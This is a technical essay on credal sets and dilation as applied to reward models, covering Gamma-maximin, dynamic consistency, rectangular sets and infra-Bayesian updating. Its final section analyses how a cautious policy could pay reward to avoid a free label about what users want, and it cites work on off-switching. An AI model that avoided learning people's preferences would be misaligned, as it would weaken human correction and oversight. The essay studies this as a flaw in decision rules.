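But the observation is irrelevant only under the member with x = 1/2. If X is very likely to be true, seeing "X" is good evidence for heads, and if X is very likely to be false, it is good evidence for tails. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Pedersen and Wheeler quote, distinguishes events that are uninformative about each other because they are independent from those that are uninformative because they interact in an unknown way. White's argument requires independence, and the observer has no grounds for assuming it.

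The annotator example makes this reply easier to accept, because few people would call a label irrelevant when the annotator might be right 90% of the time. The developer doesn't know how much to trust the label, or even whether to believe the opposite.

Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman proved in 1993 that dilation always involves such an interaction. Measure the dependence between E and H under a distribution P by

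S = P(E and H) / (P(E) · P(H)),

which is 1 if they are independent, above 1 if they are positively correlated and below 1 if they are negatively correlated. If a list of observations dilates E, then for each H on the list, S is below 1 under any member that gives E its lowest probability after H, and above 1 under any member that gives E its highest. It follows that dilation is impossible if E is independent of every H under every member. For "A is correct" and the label "A", S equals 2t, so it is 0.8 at t = 0.4 and 1.8 at t = 0.9.

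Pedersen and Wheeler tried to turn this into an exact test for dilation by also looking at members close to the two extremes. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, found cases where the test fails, and Pedersen and Wheeler (2019), in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, accept that their condition does not guarantee dilation. It fails because correlation depends on how each member's new probability compares with its old one, while dilation depends on how the new range of the whole set compares with the old range. The two comparisons agree when all the members start from the same probability, as they do in the annotator example, so the failure does not affect that example.

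Pedersen and Wheeler also separate proper dilation from improper dilation, which happens when someone builds a credal set that leaves out something they know. If a developer knows that an annotator clicks at random, t is exactly 1/2. A set that still allowed 0.4 to 0.9 would dilate, and the dilation would be improper. If the developer doesn't know how accurate the annotator is, the set leaves out no such knowledge, so the dilation is proper. Pedersen and Wheeler think White and Joyce are each half right about the coin, because a model can consistently make the toss and the announcement dependent even though the announcement leaves the estimate for the toss unchanged.

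Casper Hart and Michael Titelbaum suggest that dilation seems strange because of the kind of evidence involved. Seeing "X" face up is equivalent to learning that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true, and people have poor intuitions about "if and only if" even with single probabilities. If X has a probability of exactly 0.9, seeing "X" raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9, which many people also find surprising. Seeing the label "A" likewise amounts to learning that A is correct if and only if the annotator is right, but nobody finds it surprising that the probability that A is correct rises to 0.9 when t is 0.9. This supports Hart and Titelbaum's explanation of why the coin is puzzling, but the range of probabilities still widens.

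### Does dilation violate Reflection?

White's other objection uses Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, under which a person's current probability should equal the value they expect it to have in the future. The observer knows that their probability of heads will range from 0 to 1 after either observation. White argues that it should therefore already have that range, which conflicts with the observer's knowledge that the coin is fair.

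Every member of the credal set satisfies Reflection. The member with x = 0.9 gives heads a probability of 0.9 after "X" and 0.1 after "not X". The two observations are equally likely, so the average is 0.5. Joyce, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that the objection depends on confusing the set with the range it produces. The range is 0 to 1 after either observation, but the sets are different. After "X", every member is certain that "X" is up, and after "not X", every member is certain that it isn't. The observer therefore has no single future state of belief to adopt in advance.

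In the annotator example, even the ranges differ (0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6). To predict the result, a developer would have to combine them, and any method that did this separately for each probability in the set would give 1/2 again.

The reply explains why the observer shouldn't adopt the wide range early. It is still odd that the observer can predict losing a definite opinion about the coin and regard the process that removes it as rational.

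Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that this oddity remains even without numerical probabilities. They consider only judgements such as "I am at least as confident in p as in q". In their example, one coin is fair, so heads and tails are equally likely. Another has a black side, a grey side and an unknown bias, so the observer makes no comparison between black and grey. Somebody tosses both coins and truthfully reports either "heads if and only if black" or "heads if and only if grey".

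If the report is "heads if and only if black", only two combinations remain: heads with black and tails with grey. To go on judging heads and tails equally likely, the observer must have judged these combinations equally likely before the report. Adding "heads with grey" to both turns the first into "heads" and the second into "grey", so heads and grey must have been equally likely. Adding "tails with black" instead shows that black and tails were equally likely. Since heads and tails are equally likely, so are black and grey, which contradicts the observer's lack of opinion. The other report leads to the same contradiction, so the observer loses the judgement about the fair coin whichever report they hear.

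The argument assumes that adding the same possibility to both sides preserves equal confidence. Eva and Stern show that dropping this assumption leads to a stranger result, in which learning only the colour of the second coin removes the judgement about the first. They identify three serious responses, but don't choose between them. The observer can ignore the known chances of the fair coin, form an opinion about the unknown coin, or reject a comparative version of Reflection. For a reward model, rejecting that version of Reflection seems the least damaging, because each member of the credal set still satisfies the ordinary version. The other two options would mean ignoring the shuffle or inventing an accuracy for the annotator.

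### Other ways to update

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine whether one could avoid dilation by restricting which credal sets are reasonable or by changing the update rule. In the annotator example, the restriction would have to exclude accuracies either below or above 1/2. Without test questions, excluding either range assumes what the developer needed to find out.

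Changing the update rule has its own dangers, which *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) describes. Updating every member by Bayes' rule gives an upper probability of E given H equal to the largest value of P(E and H)/P(H) across the set. Dempster's rule instead divides the largest P(E and H) by the largest P(H), even if these come from different members.

In one of Gong and Meng's examples, the world's greatest boxer fights the world's greatest wrestler while a fair coin is tossed. Nothing is known about who will win or how the fight and the toss are related. A witness then reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of heads dilates from 1/2 to the range from 0 to 1. Under Dempster's rule, it stays at 1/2, but the boxer's chance of winning narrows from the range from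 0 to 1 to exactly 1/2, and the opposite report would have narrowed it in the same way. Gong and Meng call this contraction and find it as suspicious as dilation. If every possible report rules out the same probabilities, there seems to be no reason to wait for a report before ruling them out.

Dempster's rule can also lead to a guaranteed loss. Three prisoners, A, B and C, await execution, and one of them, chosen at random, will be pardoned. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully names B. If δ is the probability that the guard names B when A is the one pardoned, A's chance of survival is now

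δ / (1 + δ).

Since δ could be anything from 0 to 1, Bayes' rule dilates the original 1/3 to a range from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, and would also give 1/2 if the guard had named C. Together, these two results require the guard to be certain to name B and also certain to name C if A is pardoned, which is impossible.

Someone who follows the rule will accept bets that together lose money. Before the guard speaks, they would pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if A dies, because they think the probability of this is 2/3. After the guard speaks, whatever the answer, they would pay 0.45 for a bet that returns 1 if A lives. They will have paid 1.05 in total and will get back exactly 1.

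Dempster's formula wouldn't help with the annotator. It differs from Bayes' rule only when the members disagree about how likely the observation was. Here every member gives the label "A" a probability of 1/2, so the formula returns the same ranges as Bayes' rule, 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6. Gong and Meng trace these puzzles to a relationship that the model leaves unspecified, such as the guard's habits when he has a choice. For the annotator, it is the relationship between labels and correct answers, which a developer can investigate directly.

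### When evidence changes nothing

A standard defence of Bayesian methods is that people with different starting opinions will come to agree as they see more of the same evidence. Seidenfeld and his co-authors present dilation as the opposite. Stewart and Nielsen (2022), in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, answer that dilation and convergence of opinion involve different measures of uncertainty. So dilation on one question does not by itself show that the probabilities in a set will fail to converge.

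Some sets, however, really cannot learn. In the café example, the probability of r₁ (people mainly want candour) was 0.3 or 0.7. Suppose instead that a developer has no evidence and allows every probability from 0 to 1. If x is a member's probability for r₁, and an observation has probability p₁ under r₁ and p₂ under r₂, the member's new probability is

p₁x / (p₂ + (p₁ − p₂)x).

The expression is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. It changes continuously in between, so it takes every value from 0 to 1, and the new range is the same as the old one. The next observation leaves the range unchanged for the same reason. Philosophers call this belief inertia. The only exceptions are observations that have zero probability under one of the reward functions, and the Bradley-Terry formula never gives a vote zero probability.

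Ten votes for response A multiply the odds of r₁ by about 570. That was enough to settle the matter for both café members, but it raises a member that started at 0.0018 only to 0.5, and there is always another member that started lower. Removing 0 and 1 from the set makes no difference, because the remaining members still come arbitrarily close to both.

This did not trouble Peter Walley, who regarded the full range as a trivial model of complete ignorance and pointed out that ranges just short of it can give reasonable results. If the range for r₁ starts at 0.01 to 0.99, ten votes for A raise the lower end to 0.85, and twelve raise it above 0.95. Starting the lower end at 0.0001 would take 20 votes to reach 0.95, so an overly cautious choice requires only eight more votes here. Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that the full range is never a legitimate state of belief. Excluding the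 full range is a practical rule for developers, but it is hard to reconcile with defining a credal set as everything compatible with the evidence, since with no evidence that definition seems to require the full range.

Another remedy is to drop members of the set that gave the evidence a very low probability, though the Encyclopedia entry says this idea still needs to be worked out in detail. The relative-likelihood method is one version. If we apply it to the full range for r₁ with α = 0.15, the lower end of the range is still only about 1% after three votes for A, but it is 51% after four and 99% after ten. The set can now learn, but it does so abruptly, and the timing depends on α.

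If we treat each reward model in an ensemble as a distribution that is certain of its own reward function, Bayes' rule cannot change any of these distributions. No number of votes will then change the credal set or any response's lower expectation. To learn from the votes, the developer has to retrain the models or drop those that predict badly.

The annotator set has the same problem, because each member is certain of its own value of t. Updating the members by Bayes' rule would have left the range for t at 0.4 to 0.9 after any number of test questions. The questions helped only by excluding values with low relative likelihood. The ten unanimous labels can be used in the same way, since the probability that all ten annotators pick A is 17% at t = 0.9 but only 0.3% at t = 0.4. This leaves only values of t above 0.74, and every remaining member gives A a probability above 99.9% of being correct.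 But if t could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the two ends would make unanimity equally likely, and the labels alone could never show whether the annotators were reliably right or reliably wrong.

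## Does the best plan stay best after new evidence?

When an observation widens the range of probabilities, it can change which response looks best. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) describe an agent that can tell in advance that it will abandon its plan, whatever it observes. The agent minimises its largest expected loss, a rule they call minimax, which is the same as Gamma-maximin if we count a loss as a negative reward.

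In their example, the agent sees X, which is 0 or 1, and then predicts Y, which is also 0 or 1. A wrong prediction has loss 1 and a right one has loss 0. The agent knows only that Y = 1 has probability 2/3, so its credal set contains every joint distribution of X and Y with that property. The set includes distributions where X and Y are independent, where they always agree, and where they always differ.

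The best plan before seeing X is to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be. Its expected loss is 1/3 under every member of the set. Every other plan has a higher worst-case expected loss, because X doesn't help predict Y under the members that make X and Y independent.

Now the agent sees X = 0 and updates every member by Bayes' rule. The probability of Y = 1 dilates to the full range from 0 to 1, so either prediction could be certain to fail. Tossing a fair coin minimizes the agent's worst-case expected loss, at 1/2. The same happens after X = 1, so the agent always tosses the coin, which raises its expected loss from 1/3 to 1/2 under every member of the set.

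A language model could do the same, though this example is not Grünwald and Halpern's. Suppose a survey shows that two thirds of users want short answers. The policy can detect whether a message contains the word "please", but nobody has studied whether polite users want longer answers. An answer of the right length scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. Giving everyone a short answer scores 0.67 on average. If the policy first updates its set of probabilities on whether the message contains "please" and then applies Gamma-maximin, it chooses a short or long answer at random with equal probability and scores 0.5 on average.

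*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) shows that the problem also affects Ellsberg's urn. Gamma-maximin prefers bet IV (blue or yellow) to bet III (red or yellow). Suppose somebody draws a marble and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets pay. If it isn't, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1 and the probability of blue between 0 and 2/3, so III's lower expectation is now higher than IV's. Gamma-maximin therefore prefers IV before the announcement, but afterwards it either prefers III or is indifferent. The preference for IV is half of the pattern that credal sets were supposed to explain, so this inconsistency is hard to dismiss as a quirk.

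### Best choices and whole rankings

Decision theorists often call any mismatch of this kind dynamic inconsistency, but Grünwald and Halpern distinguish two requirements. Time consistency requires that a plan be optimal before the observation if and only if it is optimal after every possible observation. Dynamic consistency applies to every pair of plans. If one plan is at least as good as another after every possible observation, it must be at least as good beforehand, and if it is strictly better after all of them, it must be strictly better beforehand.

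The prediction example violates both time consistency and dynamic consistency. To separate the two, Grünwald and Halpern add an option that does better than a correct prediction whatever Y is. In the language-model version, this would be a third response that earns 2 from every user. It is best before and after the observation, so time consistency holds. But short answers for everyone still rank above the coin toss beforehand and below it afterwards, so dynamic consistency fails. A developer who tested only whether the chosen response changed would miss the problem until the third response became unavailable.

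Dynamic consistency guarantees that any plan that is optimal after every observation was also optimal before. But a plan that was optimal before may not be optimal after an observation if some member of the credal set gives that observation probability zero. When that member determines the worst case, a plan can include a poor choice after that observation without making its worst case worse. For a given credal set, dynamic consistency holds across all possible rewards and options exactly when this one-way form of time consistency does.

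### When does the adversary choose?

Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by describing two games against an adversary who wants the agent to lose.

- With an early adversary, the adversary picks a member of the credal set first. Chance then draws X from that member, both players see it, the agent acts, and chance draws Y from the same member.
- With a late adversary, both players see X first. The adversary then picks any member that gave this value of X a positive probability, the agent acts, and chance draws Y.

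They prove that in equilibrium an agent facing the early adversary follows the plan that was best before the observation, while an agent facing the late adversary makes the choice that is best after it. They see no real inconsistency as long as the agent knows which game it is playing. They acknowledge that most agents have no adversary; the games just make explicit when the worst case is chosen.

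An early adversary must pick one member for all users, which forces a trade-off. If it picks a member under which polite users want long answers, short answers fail for polite users but succeed more often with everyone else, because two thirds of all users want short answers. A late adversary avoids this trade-off because it can pick one member for polite users and a different one for the rest.

The timing matters even more when the observation is a vote. Suppose an ensemble has two reward models. Under r₁, response x earns 1 and y earns 0, and under r₂ it is the other way round. Each model is certain of its own reward function, and by the Bradley-Terry formula each gives a 73% probability that a voter picks the better response. Bayes' rule cannot change a set like this, so after any vote Gamma-maximin still tosses a coin and earns 0.5. But the plan "give whichever response the voter picks"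 earns 0.73 under both models, and Gamma-maximin selects this plan if it chooses before the vote. An ensemble whose members never change can therefore still learn from votes, provided that the developer optimises a plan for responding to them. (Grünwald and Halpern have a similar example, in which X strongly suggests which member the early adversary picked.)

They don't discuss language models, but the games seem to match two ways of using a credal set. Training resembles the game with the early adversary if the developer fixes the set and looks for the policy with the highest lower expectation over all prompts together. The trained policy is then a plan for responding to any message. Re-ranking responses at run time resembles the game with the late adversary. The system generates several candidates, updates the set on what the user has written, and returns the candidate with the highest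 lower expectation. The worst member of the set can therefore differ between conversations.

The correspondence is only approximate, since a training algorithm that takes the worst case separately for each prompt also faces a late adversary. Still, it suggests that combining the two methods is risky. The trained policy would give everyone short answers, but a re-ranker that updated on "please" would rate short and long answers equally, since each is certain to fail under at least one distribution in the set.

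### Rectangular sets

For some credal sets, the timing makes no difference. To define them, take the probabilities for X from one member P₀. For each value x, take the probabilities for Y after that value from some member Pₓ, which can be a different one each time. This gives a new distribution

Q(x, y) = P₀(x) · Pₓ(y | x).

The hull of a credal set contains every distribution we can build by recombining in this way. A set is rectangular if it equals its hull.

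Suppose a set has two members. Under both, X is a fair coin and is independent of Y, but the probability that Y = 1 is 1/3 under one member and 2/3 under the other. The hull also contains a distribution in which that probability is 1/3 after X = 0 and 2/3 after X = 1, so X is informative about Y even though it was irrelevant under both original members. Bastianello and colleagues compare the hull to an enlarged panel of experts, where each new expert combines one colleague's forecast of the observation with other colleagues' forecasts of what follows.

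Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set is rectangular, every plan that is optimal after each observation was also optimal beforehand, whatever the losses. If every member also gives every observation a positive probability, the reverse holds too, and the agent is fully time consistent. The main step of the proof, written here for rewards, is that in a rectangular set

L(plan) = min over P₀ of Σ P₀(x) · L(plan | x),

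where L(plan | x) is the plan's lower expectation after the observation x. The set contains a distribution that combines the worst continuations for all values of x, so the overall worst case is a weighted average of the separate ones. Improving the plan after one observation therefore cannot make its overall worst case any worse.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proved in 2003 that rectangularity guarantees dynamic consistency over any number of steps, provided every distribution in the set gives every observation a positive probability. They also proved that, conversely, we can represent any agent whose preferences are dynamically consistent in their framework as applying Gamma-maximin to a rectangular set.

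Rectangularity can make an agent's choices much worse. In the prediction example, for each value of X, some members of the set make Y = 1 certain and others make it impossible. The recombinations therefore include every distribution over X and Y. This loses the known probability of 2/3, so the agent tosses a coin from the start. It is now consistent, but only because it makes the worse choice both before and after it sees X.

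Knowing more about X helps only a little. If exactly half of all messages contain "please", the share of users who want short answers can be anywhere from 1/3 to 1 under the distributions in the hull, and the Gamma-maximin policy is still to toss a coin. With the two reward models, the hull includes a distribution under which voters always pick the worse response, so a policy that guards against it ignores the votes.

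Bastianello and colleagues give a starker case with Ellsberg's urn. Every member of the original set gives bet I, which pays on red, a 1/3 chance of winning and bet IV a 2/3 chance. If the agent will learn whether the marble is yellow, making the set rectangular reduces the bets' lower expectations to 1/9 and 0 respectively, so Gamma-maximin switches to bet I. Bastianello and colleagues accept this reversal because they think it reflects the extra ambiguity that the announcement introduces. They also quote Paolo Ghirardato and co-authors, who would require dynamic consistency only for rankings that ambiguity doesn't affect. That narrower requirement seems more sensible for reward models. A developer who has paid for a survey of all users shouldn't discard its result just because the policy will also see an uninformative word.

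Rectangular sets are more natural when the developer has separate evidence about each group of users and no figure for users as a whole. Recombining the set's members then discards no information. But the developer has to decide in advance which observations to prepare for, because a set that is rectangular for one kind of observation may not be rectangular for another.

### Keeping the plan

The most direct fix is to choose the best plan at the start and follow it whatever happens, which philosophers call resolute choice. A person needs willpower to do this, but a trained policy does it automatically as long as nobody changes its weights or re-ranks its responses.

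Grünwald and Halpern point out that if the credal set is convex, the best plan is also a best response to one member of the set. In the survey example, this member treats "please" and the preferred length as independent. In the example with two reward models, it gives each model a weight of one half, once we add their mixtures to the set. A policy that keeps its plan is consistent because it behaves like one that started with a single distribution and updated it by Bayes' rule. Unlike in averaging, the worst case determines the weights, so they depend on the rewards as well as the evidence and can differ between tasks even when the evidence is the same.

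The main objection to resolute choice is that it evaluates a response partly by what would have happened in conversations that never took place. Huntley and Troffaes (2012), in *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees*, study a requirement that rules this out, called subtree perfectness. Suppose someone can take scones now or move on to a choice between cake and ice cream. If they plan to refuse the scones and have ice cream, they should also choose ice cream when offered only ice cream and cake. Huntley and Troffaes find that almost no rule except maximising expected utility is subtree perfect in general, and even expected utility can fail after an event of probability zero.

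The best plan in the prediction example ignores X, but this isn't always optimal. Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring X is optimal whenever, for each distribution of Y that the set allows, the set includes a joint distribution with that distribution of Y in which X and Y are independent. They use the Monty Hall problem to show what can go wrong when this condition fails. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. As in the example of the guard and the three prisoners, the contestant doesn't know how the host chooses when both other doors hide goats.

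If switching costs a small fee, the best plan is still to switch every time, which wins the car with probability 2/3. Neither ignoring which door the host opened nor updating the whole set on it produces this plan. A contestant who ignores it keeps the first door and wins with probability 1/3. One who updates every probability in the set and then applies minimax switches about half the time and wins with probability about 1/2.

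Someone who can't commit to a plan can still foresee their later choices and take them into account, which is called sophisticated choice. In the survey example, the policy would foresee the coin toss and value reading the message at 0.5. Foresight helps only if there is an earlier decision to change. The policy could fix the length of its answer before reading the message and get 0.67, which gives it a reason to avoid evidence. In the example with two reward models, deciding early doesn't help, because a response chosen before the vote also guarantees no more than 0.5. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*, warn that working backwards from later choices under Gamma-maximin can select a plan that is inferior to another available plan, as the coin toss is here.

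### Changing the update

The remaining repairs change how the set responds to evidence. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, proposes keeping only the members that predicted the observation reasonably well. After an event A, a member P survives if

P(A) ≥ ρ · max over Q of Q(A),

where Q ranges over the set and ρ is a threshold between 0 and 1 that may depend on the event. Bayes' rule then updates the survivors. With ρ = 0 every member survives, and with ρ = 1 only those that gave A the highest probability do. This is the relative-likelihood test again, applied each time something happens instead of once to the training data.

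In Kovach's illustration, an investor consults three experts and then learns that the economy is not growing. The experts had given this outcome probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. Updating all three experts' forecasts treats the first expert as being as credible as the others, while setting ρ = 1 discards even the second, whose forecast was almost as good as the third's. Setting ρ = 0.5 keeps the second and third.

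This works well with the two reward models. The model that the vote contradicts has a relative likelihood of 0.27/0.73 = 0.37, so any higher threshold removes it, and the policy follows the vote. In the prediction example, the threshold must be above 2/3. With ρ = 0.8, the probability of Y = 1 after either observation lies between 58% and 83%, so the agent keeps predicting 1. But suppose the developer knows that exactly half of all messages contain "please". Every member then predicts the observation equally well, so no threshold removes any of them, and the agent goes back to the coin toss. The test can't always prevent dilation, because it only removes members that predicted badly, and dilation can occur even when no member did.

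Kovach also shows that early information can have too much influence. With a threshold of 0.5 and the two reward models, a first vote for x permanently removes r₂, so two later votes for y change nothing. If the same three votes arrive together, they remove r₁ instead. Only ρ = 0 guarantees that the order never matters.

Lin (2024), in *Updating under Imprecise Information*, uses a condition on safe options to derive a different rule. Under this condition, the agent should choose an uncertain action over one with a guaranteed payoff if the uncertain action is better under every identifiable account of how the information arises. The rule yields a subset of the members' updated distributions and their mixtures.

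According to Kovach, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff showed that dynamic consistency generally requires an update that also depends on which options were available and what the agent had already chosen. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions under uncertainty that AI safety researchers developed, has an update of this kind. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, implement it for small problems. Each member of the set is a pair (λμ, b), and observing an event L changes it to

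(λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

- μ is a probability distribution over complete histories, which here are pairs of values for X and Y. λ is a weight on that distribution. In the prediction example it starts at 1.
- b is an offset, an amount that counts towards the total whatever the agent does next. It starts at 0.
- L equals 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others. Multiplying μ by L keeps the probabilities of the remaining histories and removes the rest, without yet rescaling them to add up to 1.
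- g is the reward of each complete history under the agent's plan. The term λμ((1 − L)g) is the expected reward from the branches that the observation ruled out, and the update adds it to b.

If f is the reward from a response, the response's value under a member is λμ(f) + b, and the agent picks the response whose minimum value across members is highest. A final step shifts and rescales all these minimum values together so that a reward of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere is worth 1, which doesn't affect the choice. With a single member, b adds the same amount to every response's value, so the agent chooses as it would under Bayes' rule.

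In the prediction example, let a correct prediction earn 1, and suppose the plan is to predict 1 and the agent sees X = 0. Let s be a member's probability for X = 0, and let u be its probability for X = 0 and Y = 1 together. The ruled-out branch was worth 2/3 − u, so the current choices have these values:

- Predicting 1 is worth u + (2/3 − u) = 2/3 under every member.
- Tossing a coin is worth s/2 + (2/3 − u). The minimum is 1/3, under the member for which X and Y always differ.

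The agent therefore sticks to its plan. Any member that gives predicting 1 little or no chance of success after X = 0 gives it a better than 2/3 chance after X = 1, and the offset keeps the credit for that chance. By the same calculation, the policy with two reward models follows the vote.

The table compares the expected rewards. Each is the same under every member of the original set, so the comparison doesn't depend on how cautious the developer is.

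| Approach | Survey example | Survey, with "please" in exactly half of messages | Two reward models and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update every member, then choose | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Keep the original plan | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Foresee later choices | 0.67 if it can decide before reading, otherwise 0.50 | 0.67 if it can decide before reading, otherwise 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Make the set rectangular | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
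| Keep plausible members, ρ = 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Infra-Bayesian update | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The infra-Bayesian update matches the original plan in every column because it is designed to preserve that plan. It therefore faces the same objection about conversations that never took place, and it needs a record of what the policy would have done in them. The case for preserving the plan also depends on how good the original set was. If the survey turns out to be badly designed, the developer should build a new set and train again.

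Both approaches add up rewards from different prompts, which creates another problem for learned rewards because comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to a constant. Aryal and colleagues don't discuss this problem. Adding 5 to one member's rewards on the ruled-out prompts would raise that member's offset b and could change which member is the worst. Subtracting the reward of a reference policy under each member removes this arbitrariness, as it did for a single prompt.

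### How E-admissibility fares

E-admissibility handles new evidence better than Gamma-maximin, though not perfectly. Suppose a plan is best under some probability P in the set, and P gives the observation a positive probability. The rest of the plan must then be best under the updated P, since otherwise changing that part would improve the plan. So if E-admissibility rules out a choice after such an observation, it also rules out every plan that would have made that choice.

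Huntley and Troffaes showed in 2011 that one can find the E-admissible plans by working backwards. At each later decision, one discards the choices that are not E-admissible, then applies the rule again to the plans that remain. For convex sets whose members give every outcome a positive probability, this gives the same result as comparing all the plans at once. The method also works for maximality, but not for interval dominance or Gamma-maximin. It can take much less computation than comparing every plan, because a problem with n successive decisions has at least 2ⁿ plans.

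The last comparison is essential, as the prediction example shows. "Always predict 0" is right only a third of the time under every member of the set, so E-admissibility rejects it before X is observed. But after X = 0, the rule permits predicting 0 because some members make Y = 0 likely. After X = 1, it permits predicting 0 again because different members make Y = 0 likely. An agent that picks any permitted response each time could therefore always predict 0. Similarly, in a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga, choices that are permissible separately combine into a bad plan.

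Levi's tie-breaking step, which picks the E-admissible option with the highest lower expectation, doesn't solve this if the agent applies it after each observation. All mixtures of the two predictions tie for best when Y = 1 has probability 1/2, so they are all E-admissible after either value of X. The tie-break then selects the fair coin, as Gamma-maximin did.

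## Could a cautious policy prefer not to learn what people want?

A policy that applies Gamma-maximin after each observation will sometimes give up some reward to avoid free evidence, including evidence about what people want. Uncertainty seems like a good reason to ask, and a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 supports that intuition only for an agent with a single probability distribution.

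### Good's theorem

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives a compact version. An agent with a distribution p can choose an action now, or first learn which one of several observations H occurs and then choose. Learning is free, so it changes neither the available actions nor their rewards. The agent is certain to update by Bayes' rule and then pick the action with the highest expected reward. The theorem says that

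Σ p(H) · max over f of E_p(f | H) ≥ max over f of E_p(f),

where the sum runs over the possible observations. The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of choosing now.

The proof has two steps. Let f₀ be the best action now.

- After any observation, f₀ is still available, so the agent's choice is at least as good as f₀ given that observation. The left side is therefore at least Σ p(H) E_p(f₀ | H).
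- That sum equals E_p(f₀), because an action's expected reward is the average of its expected rewards after each observation.

Gamma-maximin satisfies a version of the first step, since its choice after H has a lower expectation at least as high as f₀'s. The second step fails because the worst member of the credal set can differ from one observation to the next, so the average of f₀'s later lower expectations can be below L(f₀). If the credal set is rectangular, the two are equal, and Gamma-maximin never has a reason to avoid free evidence.

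### A policy that pays to avoid a label

In the earlier example, an annotator picks the correct one of two shuffled maths answers with an unknown probability t between 0.4 and 0.9. If answer B is too long to display, the policy can either give A, which scores 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, or give a safe response that explains how to check an answer and always scores 0.45.

Without a label, response A is worth exactly 0.5, so Gamma-maximin chooses it. Seeing a label dilates that probability into a range, and A's lower expectation falls to 0.4 if the label is "A" and to 0.1 if it is "B". Both are below the safe response's 0.45, so the policy gives the safe response whichever label it sees. A policy that foresees this expects 0.45 with the label and 0.5 without it, so it would give up as much as 0.05 of expected reward to avoid a free label.

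Good's theorem applies to each member of the credal set separately, so under any single member the label is worth having or at worst useless. If t = 0.9, the best plan is to give A after "A" and the safe response after "B", which earns 0.675. If t = 0.4, the best plan is the reverse, which earns 0.525. The best way to use the label therefore depends on the member, and Gamma-maximin chooses a plan that earns less under every member than ignoring the label would.

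Randomising between A and the safe response doesn't help. If the policy gives A with probability q and the safe response otherwise, its lower expectation is 0.45 − 0.05q after "A" and 0.45 − 0.35q after "B", so q = 0 is best in both cases. Randomising would help if the policy could also give B, because a fair coin toss between A and B has an expectation of 0.5 for every value of t. The policy would then have no reason to avoid the label or to seek it.

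A policy that can commit to a plan before it sees the label does better. It would ignore the label and keep 0.5, since following the label guarantees only 0.425 and doing the opposite guarantees only 0.275. Ye explains in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* why commitment works in general. Evidence adds plans without removing any. Here the label gives the policy four plans instead of two, including the original two, so the best plan cannot be worse than before, provided the policy sticks to the plan that looked best at the start.

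Ye extends this to evidence of different quality. Someone with a forecast that is right 90% of the time can imitate one that is right 80% of the time by following the better forecast with probability 7/8 and doing the opposite otherwise. A policy that commits therefore never prefers an annotator with a known accuracy of 80% to one with 90%.

A worse safe response can make a policy that only foresees its choices more willing to avoid the label. If the safe response scores 0.2, the policy gives A after "A" and the safe response after "B". That guarantees a score of only 0.3, so the policy would give up as much as 0.2 to avoid the label. Better knowledge of the annotator has the opposite effect. If test questions narrow the range for t to between 0.6 and 0.93, and the safe response is back at 0.45, following the label guarantees 0.525. The policy would then give up as much as 0.025 to see the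 label.

### Where the aversion comes from

The label example is adapted from one of Teddy Seidenfeld's, which Pedersen and Wheeler use in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*. An event G has a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and somebody tosses a fair coin independently of G. A bet pays $1 if G occurs and the coin lands heads, or if neither happens. Otherwise it loses $1. The alternative is a certain loss of $0.50. Before the toss, the bet's expected value is exactly $0. After the agent sees either result, the bet's lower expectation is −$0.80, so an agent using Gamma-maximin accepts the certain loss. If the agent foresees this, it refuses to look at the coin, even though looking is free.

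An agent can prefer not to learn something even without dilation. Ye reports a more general explanation by Peter Wakker, based on the independence axiom. Suppose an agent prefers one option to another on its own, but reverses that preference when both are part of the same larger gamble. If it learned how the gamble turned out before choosing, it would choose the option it currently likes less, so it prefers not to know. An agent using gamma-maximin did this with the two coin bets and the die. Seeing the die roll gives it no information about the coin and widens no probability range, but it would pay up to £2 to choose before seeing the roll.

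### Rules that permit refusing and rules that require it

Someone who uses credal sets can respond by returning to a single distribution, accepting that refusing free evidence is sometimes rational, or looking for a decision rule that avoids the problem when choices come in sequence. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Steele and Bradley (2016) accept some refusals, but they prefer decision theories that permit refusing free evidence to theories that require refusing it.

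Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, illustrates the difference with the painted coin and a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The bet is worth $5 before the agent looks at the coin. Once the agent has looked, maximality permits both taking the bet and declining it. Molinari extends maximality to choices between sets of options and finds that it permits both looking and not looking, even if not looking costs a small amount. Molinari also reports that Steele and Bradley show their sequential version of maximality always permits learning free evidence.

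E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance never rule out learning, as long as the agent judges it by any plan made up of permitted choices. This follows from Good's theorem. Under any one probability distribution in the set, learning first and then choosing the action with the highest expected value is at least as good as anything the agent could do without learning. E-admissibility permits that action after every observation, and maximality and interval dominance permit everything that E-admissibility does.

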